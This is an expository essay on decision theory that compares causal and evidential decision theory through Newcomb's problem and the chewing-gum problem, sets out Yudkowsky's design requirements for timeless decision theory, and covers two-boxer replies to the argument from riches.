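# Designing a decision theory that agrees with causal decision theory when only actions matter and departs from it when decisions are predicted

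## Causal and evidential decision theory, and where they disagree

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that a rational agent weighs each possible outcome by how good it is and by how likely it is if the agent acts in a given way. They disagree about what that "if" means. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about, holding fixed everything they do not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good an outcome the agent should expect on learning that it has done the act. The two theories usually give the same advice in ordinary choices, but they differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The most discussed cases involve a predictor, someone who has worked out in advance what the agent will choose.

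Philosophers have argued over the two rules for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) proposed a third theory that would agree with CDT when outcomes depend only on what an agent does, but could depart from it when they also depend on what the agent is going to decide. The proposal and the objections to it rely on a few definitions and two puzzles, each of which poses a problem for one of the older rules.

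### Acts, outcomes and expected utility

A decision problem consists of the acts open to an agent, their possible outcomes, a number for each outcome (its utility) that measures how much the agent wants it, and the agent's probabilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability if the agent does the act. The agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility.

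A stock example shows why the weights have to depend on the act. A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that studying is a waste of effort if she is going to pass and also if she is going to fail, so she should not study. She is relying on the principle of dominance, which tells an agent to prefer one act to another when the first is better in every possible state of the world. Her argument fails because studying changes her chance of passing. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a university course chapter, assigns her a utility of 5 for passing with fun, 1 for passing without any fun, −2 for failing with fun and −8 for failing without any fun. She has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not.

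Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

Do not study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

So she should study, even though, pass or fail, she would have been happier without the work.

Dominance reasoning is therefore safe only when the states are independent of the acts. Causal and evidential theorists both accept this, but the course chapter traces their disagreement to the meaning of "independent". A causal theorist requires only that the act have no influence on which state obtains. An evidential theorist requires the stronger condition that learning the agent had done the act would not change the probability of any state.

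### The two formulas

EDT reads "the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*" as an ordinary conditional probability, P(o | a), which is the probability of *o* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. With U(o) for the utility of an outcome, and the sum running over all outcomes, the rule is to maximise

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

The ratio is undefined when the probability of *a* is zero, so *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) excludes from EDT's comparison any act the agent is certain it will not do.

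Causal theorists object that a conditional probability measures evidence, and evidence is not influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss makes heads on the second more probable, yet the first toss does nothing to the second. To count influence alone, CDT tells the agent to maximise

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o),

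where P(o | do(a)) is the probability that *o* would come about if something set the act to *a* from outside and left alone whatever the act does not affect.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and is newer than causal decision theory itself. In a 1972 letter, Robert Stalnaker suggested that an agent should use the probability of the conditional "if I did *a*, this state would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978, and Brian Skyrms and David Lewis soon produced versions that avoid such conditionals and instead sort the possibilities by what the agent cannot influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold. Pearl's version is practical because anyone can compute it from a diagram.

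### Causal graphs and intervention

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its direct effect. Every variable comes with probabilities for its values given its direct causes. Yudkowsky explains the method with a pavement, and three of his variables are enough to show it:

rain → wet pavement → slippery pavement

The graph amounts to a claim about how the probabilities multiply:

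P(rain, wet, slippery) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) × P(slippery | wet).

Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, and that the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Someone who sees a wet pavement should raise the probability of rain to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, but someone who wets the pavement with a bucket of water should leave it at 20%. Emptying the bucket is an intervention. To model it, we set the pavement variable to "wet", cut the arrows that lead into it, and recompute only what lies downstream. In the formula, this means deleting the factor P(wet | rain) and putting "wet" into what remains. Both the observation and the intervention make the pavement more likely to be slippery, because slipperiness lies downstream of wetness, but only the observation changes the probability of rain.

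CDT treats the agent's act as an intervention, which cuts the causal arrows into the act. If everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it, cutting those arrows makes no difference, and P(o | a) equals P(o | do(a)). Yudkowsky and Soares use this condition to derive that the two theories agree in simple settings. Outside such settings, EDT needs only the probabilities, whereas CDT also needs a causal graph, and several graphs can fit the same probabilities. For example, a correlation between rain and wet pavements does not by itself show which causes which. The graph is therefore a premise of CDT's calculation, but *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes decision theorists for tending to treat such diagrams as rough aids to thought.

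### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. The agent knows all this and cares only about money.

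| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In a causal graph of the problem, the agent's earlier state of mind has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of box B, and the contents and the act together determine the payoff. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow that comes from the state of mind, so box B keeps whatever probability of being full the agent already gave it. Call that probability *p*, and let utility equal dollars. CDT then yields:

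Only box B: p × 1,000,000

Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000 at every value of *p*. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that the agent can reach this verdict without calculating either expected utility.

An agent that follows EDT conditions the probability that box B is full on its choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about either choice, taking only box B has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and it would do so for any predictor with accuracy above 50.05%, the point at which the two expected utilities are equal.

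Supporters of each answer have an argument they find close to decisive. Two-boxers imagine a friend who can see into box B and wishes the agent well. Whether she sees a million dollars or an empty box, she will hope that the agent takes both boxes. If the agent already knows what a better-informed friend would advise, it seems perverse to do something else. One-boxers point out that almost everyone who took only box B got a million dollars, while almost everyone who took both got a thousand, and that the agent is free to choose which group to join.

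CDT and EDT can disagree even without a superhuman predictor. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma from the course chapter, two prisoners who cannot communicate must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight. Confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does, so CDT recommends it. But suppose each is 80% confident that the other, who thinks in much the same way, will make the same choice. Under EDT, the expected sentence is then 2.4 years for staying silent and 4 years for confessing, so EDT recommends silence.

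### The chewing-gum problem

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, a one-boxer could adopt EDT and stop there. Yudkowsky sets beside it a case in which EDT seems to give the bad advice. In an imaginary world, researchers discover that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. A second team then finds that the gum is not to blame. A gene, CGTA, makes its carriers prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, while chewing gum helps to kill the bacteria responsible. The team publishes these death rates:

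| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

An agent that does not know whether it carries the gene, and that cares only about survival, must decide whether to chew. (Many philosophers know the problem in a variant about smoking, in which a lesion causes both the habit and lung cancer.) The causal graph again has three variables. The gene has an arrow to chewing and an arrow to abscesses, and chewing has an arrow to abscesses. The two theories put different probabilities on the gene:

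P(death | chew) = Σ P(gene | chew) × P(death | gene, chew)

P(death | do(chew)) = Σ P(gene) × P(death | gene, chew)

Here each sum runs over the two possibilities, gene present and gene absent. Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers carry the gene, and that half the population chews, so that half the population carries it. An agent that follows EDT first updates its probability of having the gene on the choice under consideration:

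Chew: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%

Abstain: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

It abstains. For an agent that follows CDT, the intervention cuts the arrow from gene to chewing, and the probability of having the gene stays at one half for both acts:

Chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%

Abstain: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

It chews, and it would chew under any other prior, because the prior changes only the size of the gap. If *g* is the probability of having the gene, chewing lowers the risk of death by 3 + 7*g* percentage points, which is at least 3 and reaches 10 when the agent is certain it has the gene.

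The causal answer looks right this time. By abstaining, the agent would avoid bad news about its genes but give up the only protection available to it.

Defenders of EDT deny that their theory has this consequence. The gene presumably works by making people want gum, and Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that an agent who notices the craving already has any evidence about the gene that chewing would provide. Among people with the same craving, chewers and abstainers are equally likely to carry the gene, so an agent that follows EDT will chew as well. This is called the "tickle defence", after the noticeable tickle of desire. Eells extended it to agents who cannot read their own desires. Such an agent makes a tentative decision, treats that decision as evidence, and reconsiders, repeating this until its choice stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that nothing guarantees the process will end. A worse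 difficulty for a one-boxer is that Eells concluded the same procedure leads an agent following EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and so to miss out on the million dollars.

### Nozick's question

So neither theory, as it stands, recommends both chewing the gum and taking only box B. Gibbard and Harper thought that no theory should. They held that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a problem of the gum type, in which King Solomon wonders whether to send for another man's wife, knowing that rulers who do such things tend to lose their thrones, though for other reasons. In both problems, a fact settled before the choice influences both the act and the outcome the agent cares about most. One act is better whatever that fact is, but doing it is a sign that the fact is unfavorable. Yudkowsky and Soares show that, for an agent following EDT, the probabilities in Newcomb's problem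 become those of the smoking variant just by relabeling a disposition to take both boxes as "lesion" and a full box as "alive".

Nozick believed that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he did not think its resemblance to the gum problem settled the matter. In the passage that Yudkowsky quotes from the 1969 paper, he grants that the case for the dominant act is less clear in Newcomb's problem than in the two gum-type problems he discusses alongside it. He adds that anyone who argues from the clear cases to the unclear one may have to explain why they differ in clarity if they differ in nothing else. He also asks one-boxers what difference between the problems makes it right to follow dominance in one and wrong in the other.

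## What the theory must do on each kind of problem

Yudkowsky begins his answer to Nozick's question with a test from CDT itself. Suppose a CDT agent hears about each problem well in advance and can bind itself to a choice. It will bind itself to take only box B, because a resolution made before the predictor examines the agent will cause her to fill the box. It has no reason to bind itself to avoid gum, because no resolution will change its genes. By CDT's standards, then, the two problems differ in structure, even though one can draw them with the same arrows.

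To repair a decision theory, he generally advises finding a class of problems that the old theory solves, then a wider class that also includes the problem it fails, and then looking for a procedure that solves the wider class. For CDT, he calls the narrower class "action-determined" and the wider one "decision-determined". The new theory should agree with CDT on the narrower class and choose the decision with the best reward on the wider one.

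### Mechanisms and decision types

A problem's mechanism is a method for computing the outcome that each agent gets. One can write it as a short program that reads facts about the world, changes them and perhaps flips coins on the way to a payoff. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the program has two steps:

1. At 7 a.m., if the agent is the type that takes only box B, put $1,000,000 in box B. Otherwise leave it empty.
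2. At 8 a.m., give the agent the contents of whichever boxes an agent of its type takes.

Both steps refer to the agent's decision type, which is the choice it makes, or would make, at a given decision, whatever its reasoning. Only the final act counts, so someone who resolves to take one box and then takes both was a two-boxer all along. If a seizure sometimes makes people do something they did not decide to do, Yudkowsky treats the seizure as a random step after the decision.

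A problem is decision-determined if its mechanism uses no fact about the agent except its decision type at a decision the agent is certain to face. (Decisions that the agent faces only in some branches require complete plans and raise their own difficulties.) A problem is action-determined if its mechanism uses no fact about the agent except acts the agent has already performed. An ordinary bet on a horse is action-determined because the bookmaker pays according to the slip the customer handed in.

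The classes are defined by mechanism because checking whether people who chose alike have fared alike can put a problem in the wrong class. Yudkowsky gives an example in which nearly everyone chooses vaccine A and is ill for a week, while the few who choose vaccine B are ill for a month. Everyone who has tried B had a certain genotype. People with the other genotype would be ill for only a day after taking B, and if they know this, they are foolish to choose A. The mechanism uses the genotype, so the problem is not decision-determined, even though people who chose alike have fared alike. People who choose alike can also fare differently in a problem that is decision-determined. If a predictor is right only 90% of the time, some one-boxers get a million dollars and others get nothing, but the mechanism still uses no fact about them except their decision type.

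Both definitions exclude problems that reward an agent for how it thinks. A later reference entry on the same idea, *fair problem class*, gives the example of paying an agent $10 for choosing X over Y only if it chose X because it comes first in the alphabet. The entry also widens the class slightly by letting payoffs depend on an agent's policies as well as its choices. Later writers study a formal counterpart called "extensional" problems.

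### How the two classes fit together

Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. Wherever the mechanism refers to the act the agent performed at some decision, we can write "the type of choice the agent makes at that decision" instead. The payoffs stay the same, because the agent's act always matches its type. We cannot translate in the other direction, because the 7 a.m. step in Newcomb's problem refers to a choice the agent has not yet made, so there is no past act to put in its place.

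Problems in the two classes can look alike. If an agent plays Newcomb's game repeatedly against a predictor who relies only on the agent's record in earlier rounds, each prediction depends only on acts already performed. An agent following CDT will then take one box in the first round, giving up $1,000 to make a million more likely in the second. But suppose the game lasts exactly five rounds and the predictor also reasons about what the agent is going to do. She can see that it will take both boxes in the last round, when it no longer has a reputation to protect, so she leaves box B empty. The agent then has nothing to gain from a good record in the fourth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The predictions now depend on the agent's future choices, so the problem is no longer action-determined.

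Nozick's own version of Newcomb's problem is not decision-determined, and therefore not action-determined either, because the outcome depends on how the agent reaches its choice. As Yudkowsky points out, a footnote to the 1969 paper stipulates that the predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin. An agent who takes only box B after thinking the matter over gets $1,000,000, while one who takes only box B because a coin came up heads gets nothing. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's Problem* removes the difficulty by supposing that the predictor can foresee coin flips. One could also list "flip a coin" as a third option with its own payoff, but that would be a different problem.

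### Why CDT does as well as any rule on action-determined problems

In an action-determined problem with a single decision, the outcome is some function f(a, w) of the act *a* and the rest of the world *w*, including any coin flips. Every agent that does *a* therefore has the same chance of each outcome *o*. Cutting the causal arrows into the act does not change that chance, because the agent's state of mind affects the outcome only through the act. So the probability that CDT uses, P(o | do(a)), is the true chance of *o* for anyone who does *a*. CDT picks the act with the highest expected utility, and any rival theory must choose from the same acts, so no rival can do better on average if the agent knows the mechanism.

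When only actions matter, nothing responds to the agent's plans until it carries them out, so in a series of decisions, the plan that looks best at the start continues to look best. An agent following CDT therefore has no reason to give anything up to commit to that plan in advance, and free information cannot hurt it.

EDT passes the same test, because it agrees with CDT when an act correlates only with what it causes. Matching CDT here is therefore little evidence for a new theory, unless the theory also does better where CDT does badly.

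Outside this class, CDT's guarantees lapse. Yudkowsky describes a Newcomb problem in which, 10% of the time, the predictor waits to see the agent's choice before she fills box B. Suppose that she never errs, and let *p* be the agent's probability that box B is already full if she moved first. CDT then yields:

Only box B: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × p × 1,000,000 = 100,000 + 900,000p

Both boxes: 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × (p × 1,000,000 + 1,000) = 1,000 + 900,000p

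The agent takes only box B, the predictor foresees this, and the agent gets $1,000,000 every time. Suppose that before the predictor acts, a friend offers to tell the agent whether the predictor will move first this time. If the agent listens, 90% of the time it will learn that the predictor moves first, take both boxes and get $1,000. Its average falls to 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = $100,900. The agent can work this out in advance, so it should be willing to pay up to $899,100 to avoid hearing the friend's answer, even though the answer is true and relevant.

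### Gloria

To show what success on the wider class would look like, Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria. In a decision-determined problem, any two agents of the same decision type face the same chances, so there is a single map from decision types to probabilities of outcomes. Gloria knows this map. For each decision type *d* she computes

EU(d) = Σ P(o for agents of type d) × U(o),

picks a type with the highest total and makes the corresponding choice. She breaks ties alphabetically. When the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 90% accurate about both types, Gloria's sums are:

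Only box B: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = $101,000

She takes only box B. If the predictor's accuracy is *p*, Gloria does so whenever

p × 1,000,000 > p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, so the condition is 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, which is also EDT's threshold. The predictor needs to beat a coin toss by only one twentieth of a percentage point, because the sum Gloria controls is a thousand times larger than the sum in box A. At 50% accuracy, when the prediction is uninformative, Gloria prefers both boxes by $1,000, as a CDT agent does. If the predictor is right about one-boxers with probability *q* and about two-boxers with probability *r*, the same algebra gives the condition q + r > 1.001.

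Gloria can leave $1,000 on the table without believing that her choice affects what is already in the box. She could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem, compares the entries in a list and prints the best one. The predictor who examined this program at 7 a.m. found that it would take only one box, because it was always going to reason this way. An agent following CDT can do equally well if it has the chance to commit to taking one box before the predictor acts. Gloria does better when neither of them knows about the problem in advance.

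No other agent can beat Gloria on a decision-determined problem, because every agent has some decision type and she has one of the best. She is therefore reflectively consistent on these problems, meaning that by her own standards she would not replace her way of deciding with another. She also gains nothing from deciding early, because the mechanism does not depend on when an agent decides. This does not settle whether she is rational or whether CDT's lower winnings count against it. Yudkowsky claims only that she can be constructed.

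### Determinative symmetry

Yudkowsky explains Gloria's success by a principle he calls determinative symmetry: when deciding, an agent should consider everything it believes its decision determines.

His illustration begins with an action-determined problem. Randy, who follows CDT, must press one of two buttons. The brown button pays him $1,000 and the orange one pays $10,000. The future payment cannot influence his choice, but his belief about it can, and if that belief is accurate, the outcome of the act helps determine the act through the belief. Now suppose that pressing the orange button also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due on Wednesday, and that Randy knows this but for some reason does not consider it when deciding. He presses the orange button and loses the million. His act determines whether he receives each of the three sums, but only the $1,000 and the $10,000 influenced his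 choice.

On this account, an agent following CDT makes the same kind of mistake in Newcomb's problem. It may know that its decision type determined the contents of box B, but it compares its options by intervening on the act, which cuts the link between the act and the prediction. Its knowledge, unlike Gloria's, therefore never affects the comparison.

The principle identifies what goes wrong but does not yet give a procedure for deciding. An agent could consider everything its decision determines and still choose the worst option, so the principle needs a rule for maximising. It also leaves open how an agent can find out what its decision determines. A causal theorist will reply that the contents of box B do not depend on the decision in any sense that should matter to the agent, and the principle alone is not enough to refute this objection.

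### What Gloria does not cover

Gloria is given the map from the start. In a philosopher's story, the philosopher supplies it, but a real agent would have to work it out from its beliefs about predictors, copies and itself. This is most of the work of building a theory, and the construction of Gloria assumes that someone has already done it.

Gloria also has no advice on problems that depend only partly on decision types, which Yudkowsky calls "decision-contaminated". He adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a hitchhiker stranded in the desert promises to reward a driver once they reach town. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20, the reward is $100, and the driver is selfish and will help only if he expects the hitchhiker to pay. If the driver could read intentions perfectly, the hitchhiker's fate would depend on whether he was the type to pay. But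 real drivers judge by faces. Some honest people blush easily, and some people who sincerely believe they will pay end up not paying. The outcome then depends on the hitchhiker's beliefs and how he reasons, as well as on his choice.

Contaminated problems may be the usual case. The blog post *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* objects to treating an imperfect predictor as one who is sometimes perfect and otherwise guesses at random. Real predictors will seldom have the same success rate against every algorithm. The post concludes that which algorithm does best in practice may depend more on other factors than on performance in the narrow class of problems for which Yudkowsky designed his theory.

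Yudkowsky reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if other people's treatment of an agent depends on its dispositions even to a degree of 0.0001, CDT is computing the wrong quantity. He is right about the quantity, but the error often doesn't change the choice. Against a predictor who is right 50.01% of the time, Gloria takes both boxes, as CDT does, though she values the second box at $800 and CDT values it at $1,000. Such a slight dependence matters more when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much money to put into each of several ventures.

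A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an earlier blog post on the same class of problems, found a case in which CDT does better than timeless decision theory (TDT), the theory Yudkowsky went on to propose. Pairs of programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and its partner gets nothing. A contestant enters one program against others that run TDT. The TDT programs know what the contestant has entered, but not whether they are playing against it or against one another, and they assign equal probability to each. If the contestant enters a CDT program, it will defect. A TDT program that cooperates can then expect 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5, since another TDT program would cooperate too. If it defects, it can expect only 1. It therefore cooperates, and the CDT program gets 6, whereas a TDT program in its place would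 have cooperated and got 5.

The reply was that the example falls outside the class. If a TDT program in the contestant's place defected, the other TDT programs would reason the same way and defect too, leaving it with 1. Defection therefore earns 6 for one algorithm and 1 for another. This reply protects the claim that TDT does best on its own class, but it leaves the contestant without advice, and the post's author granted that the dilemma was interesting.

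### A rule that switches between CDT and Gloria

Yudkowsky imagines Reena, a CDT agent who can make binding resolutions. She resolves to do what Gloria would do on any problem that is decision-determined but not action-determined. Her reason is causal, since the resolution will influence what later predictors foresee and so what they put in their boxes. Yudkowsky concludes that she has turned herself into Gloria. But by Reena's own standards, she should cover only those predictions that her resolution can still influence. If a predictor examined her yesterday, then according to CDT she gains nothing by resolving today to leave $1,000 behind. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* seems closer to the truth when it says a self-modifying CDT agent would become "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

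Suppose we set aside how Reena came by her rule and adopt it as a theory, with CDT as the default wherever Gloria has no answer. The agent must then know what class of problem it faces, though some uncertainty about this is harmless. Gloria already agrees with CDT on action-determined problems, so an agent that cannot tell whether a decision-determined problem is also action-determined can do what Gloria does. An agent that is unsure which of two decision-determined mechanisms is at work can treat them as one mechanism that begins with a coin flip, and this combined mechanism is also decision-determined.

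At the edge of the class, the rule's recommendation can change abruptly for no good reason. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem falls outside the class because of its clause about coin flips. An agent that isn't considering a coin flip has the same prospects with or without that clause, but the rule still falls back on CDT, so the agent takes both boxes. Against a predictor with 90% accuracy, it gets $799,000 less on average than it would by taking one box.

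### Where the gum problem belongs

The definitions also exclude the chewing-gum problem, which was supposed to count against EDT. In that problem, the agent's chance of death depends on the CGTA gene, which is neither an act nor a decision type. People who chew do not all face the same risk, since carriers of the gene die far more often. Taken literally, the problem is neither action-determined nor decision-determined, so the specification so far does not require the new theory to recommend chewing.

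The natural repair is to count the gene as part of the agent's world, like the weather. Yudkowsky does not state this repair, but he seems to rely on it in a parallel case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Each person in an experiment drinks one of two randomly assigned sodas. The first causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second causes one for vanilla. Everyone who drank the first soda will receive $1,000,000. Each person then chooses an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla receive an extra $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who ate each flavor had drunk the matching soda. Yudkowsky groups eating vanilla with taking only box B as decisions Gloria would make.

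If we treat the soda as part of the world, the mechanism awards the million by a fair coin toss and adds $1,000 for vanilla. We can then set Gloria's sums beside those of EDT, with the 90% version of Newcomb's problem for comparison:

| | EDT | Gloria |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: only box B | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Newcomb: both boxes | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| Soda: chocolate | $900,000 | $500,000 |
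| Soda: vanilla | $101,000 | $501,000 |

For EDT the two problems are numerically the same. Gloria distinguishes them by the mechanism that produces the statistics. In Newcomb's problem, the 90% figure arises because the predictor responds to what the agent is going to choose. In the soda problem, it arises because the soda influences what people choose, and no one hands out sodas based on those choices.

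The gum problem has the same result. Its mechanism assigns a gene at random and, after the agent chews or abstains, applies the matching death rate. The only remaining fact about the agent that it uses is an act already performed, so the problem becomes action-determined, and CDT and Gloria both recommend chewing. The repair also makes sense of the vaccine example, since people with different genotypes now count as facing different problems, each with its own best choice.

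But the repair needs a limit. If we may reclassify any fact about the agent as part of the world, a defender of CDT can reclassify the disposition to take both boxes, and Yudkowsky observes that CDT treats this disposition just as it would treat a gene. We could reclassify only those facts that we can hold fixed while the choice varies. This would include the gene, because the published table gives death rates both for carriers who chew and for carriers who abstain, but it would exclude a decision type, because an agent who chooses differently has a different type. The limit works well enough for genes that merely incline people to chew. If a gene fully determined whether people chew, no carriers would abstain, so the table would have no death rate for them, and we could not use this limit to decide whether the gene is a background fact or the decision itself.

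*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) uses a case in which the hidden cause is more clearly separate from the agent. A parasite sometimes makes its host ill and, by assumption, also makes the host fond of cats. If illness lowers utility by *B* and enjoying cats raises it by a small amount *s*, EDT recommends enjoying cats only when *s*/*B* exceeds the difference in the rate of illness between people who enjoy cats and people who do not. If *B* is a hundred times *s*, EDT recommends against enjoying cats when that difference is more than one percentage point. CDT recommends enjoying them whatever the difference, since the agent either has the parasite or does not. Both procedures start from a causal network already drawn with the parasite upstream of the decision. Altair lists as an open problem how an agent could derive such a network, including itself,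 from its data.

### Requirements for a candidate theory

A theory that fulfils the design has to do the following:

1. On action-determined problems, it chooses as CDT does.
2. On decision-determined problems for which the agent knows the map, it chooses as Gloria does. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking only box B if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05% and both boxes if it is below.
3. It recommends chewing the gum and eating the vanilla ice cream, and it gives a criterion for which facts about the agent to hold fixed when comparing choices.
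4. It tells the agent how to work out what depends on its decision, where Gloria simply receives the map.
5. It gives advice when outcomes depend partly on the agent's choice and partly on how the agent thinks, and this advice does not jump when a slight or irrelevant dependence on its thinking appears.
6. It applies a single rule to every problem, without asking the agent to classify the problem first, and the rule rests on principles that have some appeal apart from the money they earn.
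7. On decision-determined problems, it is reflectively consistent, and an agent that follows it never pays to bind itself in advance or to avoid free information.

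## Whether causal decision theory's losses show that it is wrong

The design requires a theory to recommend taking only box B in Newcomb's problem, because agents that do so end up with more money. A defender of CDT can reject this requirement by arguing that taking both boxes is rational and that the people who do it end up poorer through no fault of their own. If that is right, a theory built to match the winnings of Gloria, the agent who picks the best-rewarded decision type, recommends an irrational choice in this problem.

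### The argument from riches

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" People who take only box B predictably finish with more money, on average, than people who take both. Everyone knows this beforehand and wants only money, so people who take both boxes seem to be choosing badly by their own standards. This complaint is as old as modern decision theory. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) takes its statement of the complaint from a 2012 paper by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price.

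Gibbard and Harper answered the taunt in 1978 without disputing the facts. They wrote that if someone who is good at predicting behavior pays well for irrational choices, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". A large enough prize for believing that the sky is green would also make the believers rich without making their belief reasonable.

James Joyce developed this answer in a dialogue in his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, which Yudkowsky quotes. A psychologist has already put $1,000,000 in a person's bank account if he predicted that she would refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene refused and is rich, while Rachel took the $1,000 and got nothing more. Rachel explains that she and the psychologist both knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get whatever she did. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel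 admits that she does, and Irene thinks she has won the argument. But Joyce writes that Rachel "is wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

The gum problem shows why this distinction is reasonable. A carrier of the CGTA gene who chews gum may well envy a non-carrier who abstains, but copying the non-carrier's choice would raise her own risk of death from 89% to 99%. Rachel likewise thinks of her type as something her choice cannot change.

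Spencer and Wells make the same point in *Why Take Both Boxes?* by imagining that each agent chooses in a room containing only the boxes. One-boxers nearly always choose in a room with $1,001,000 and leave $1,000 behind. Two-boxers nearly always choose in a room with $1,000 and take it all. One-boxers end up richer because their rooms contain more money. When two agents' rooms have the same contents, a two-boxer always leaves with $1,000 more than a one-boxer. Wells similarly distinguishes, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions.

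It is harder to say in general which comparisons are fair. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a debate between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. When Erica asks which comparison would be fair, Chloe appeals to familiar formulations of CDT but eventually has to reject them.

### Taking both boxes without relying on dominance

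The usual argument for taking both boxes relies on causal dominance, the principle that you should never choose an option if another is better in every state that you cannot influence. Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they think this principle is false. In their counterexample, an agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the box of that color. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expects the agent not to choose and left the other empty. The agent gets a further $5 for using its right hand. The predictor has scanned only half of the agent's brain, so she is right 90% of the time about right-handed presses but only 50% about left-handed ones.

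Whichever button the agent presses, and whatever the boxes contain, using the right hand pays $5 more. Causal dominance therefore rules out the left hand, and so does CDT. The average winnings favor it:

Right hand: 0.1 × 105 + 0.9 × 5 = $15

Left hand: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = $50

The two-boxer's excuse does not apply here, because every agent chooses in a room with $105 in it. Spencer and Wells conclude that left-handed agents are richer because they choose better. They therefore accept that wealth is a sign of rationality when opportunities are equal, and that CDT fails this test. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) also criticizes CDT for choices that lose money. It describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money in expectation, then extends it to a "diachronic Dutch book", a series of choices over time that together guarantee a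 loss.

Spencer and Wells still need a reason to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Theirs begins with the "actual value" of an option, which is the value of the outcome that would result from choosing it. An agent that knew all the relevant facts should choose the option with the highest actual value, but agents often cannot tell which option that is. Suppose the middle of three boxes contains $9, one of the outer boxes contains $10, and the other is empty. An agent that doesn't know which outer box contains the $10 should take the $9, even though it is certain that another box is better.

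They propose that an agent must choose the option with the highest actual value whenever it has "stable access" to that value. An agent has stable access if it can know which option is best, and could still know this on the supposition that it will take that option. The agent in the button game lacks stable access. If it expects to press the white button with its right hand, it has reason to think the money is in the black box, but if it supposes that it will press the black button instead, it has reason to think the money is in the white one. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what either option is worth, but it knows that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, and it would still know this after deciding to take both. It therefore has stable access and must take both. The argument uses no formula for expected utility, so a one-boxer cannot dismiss it as a restatement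 of CDT.

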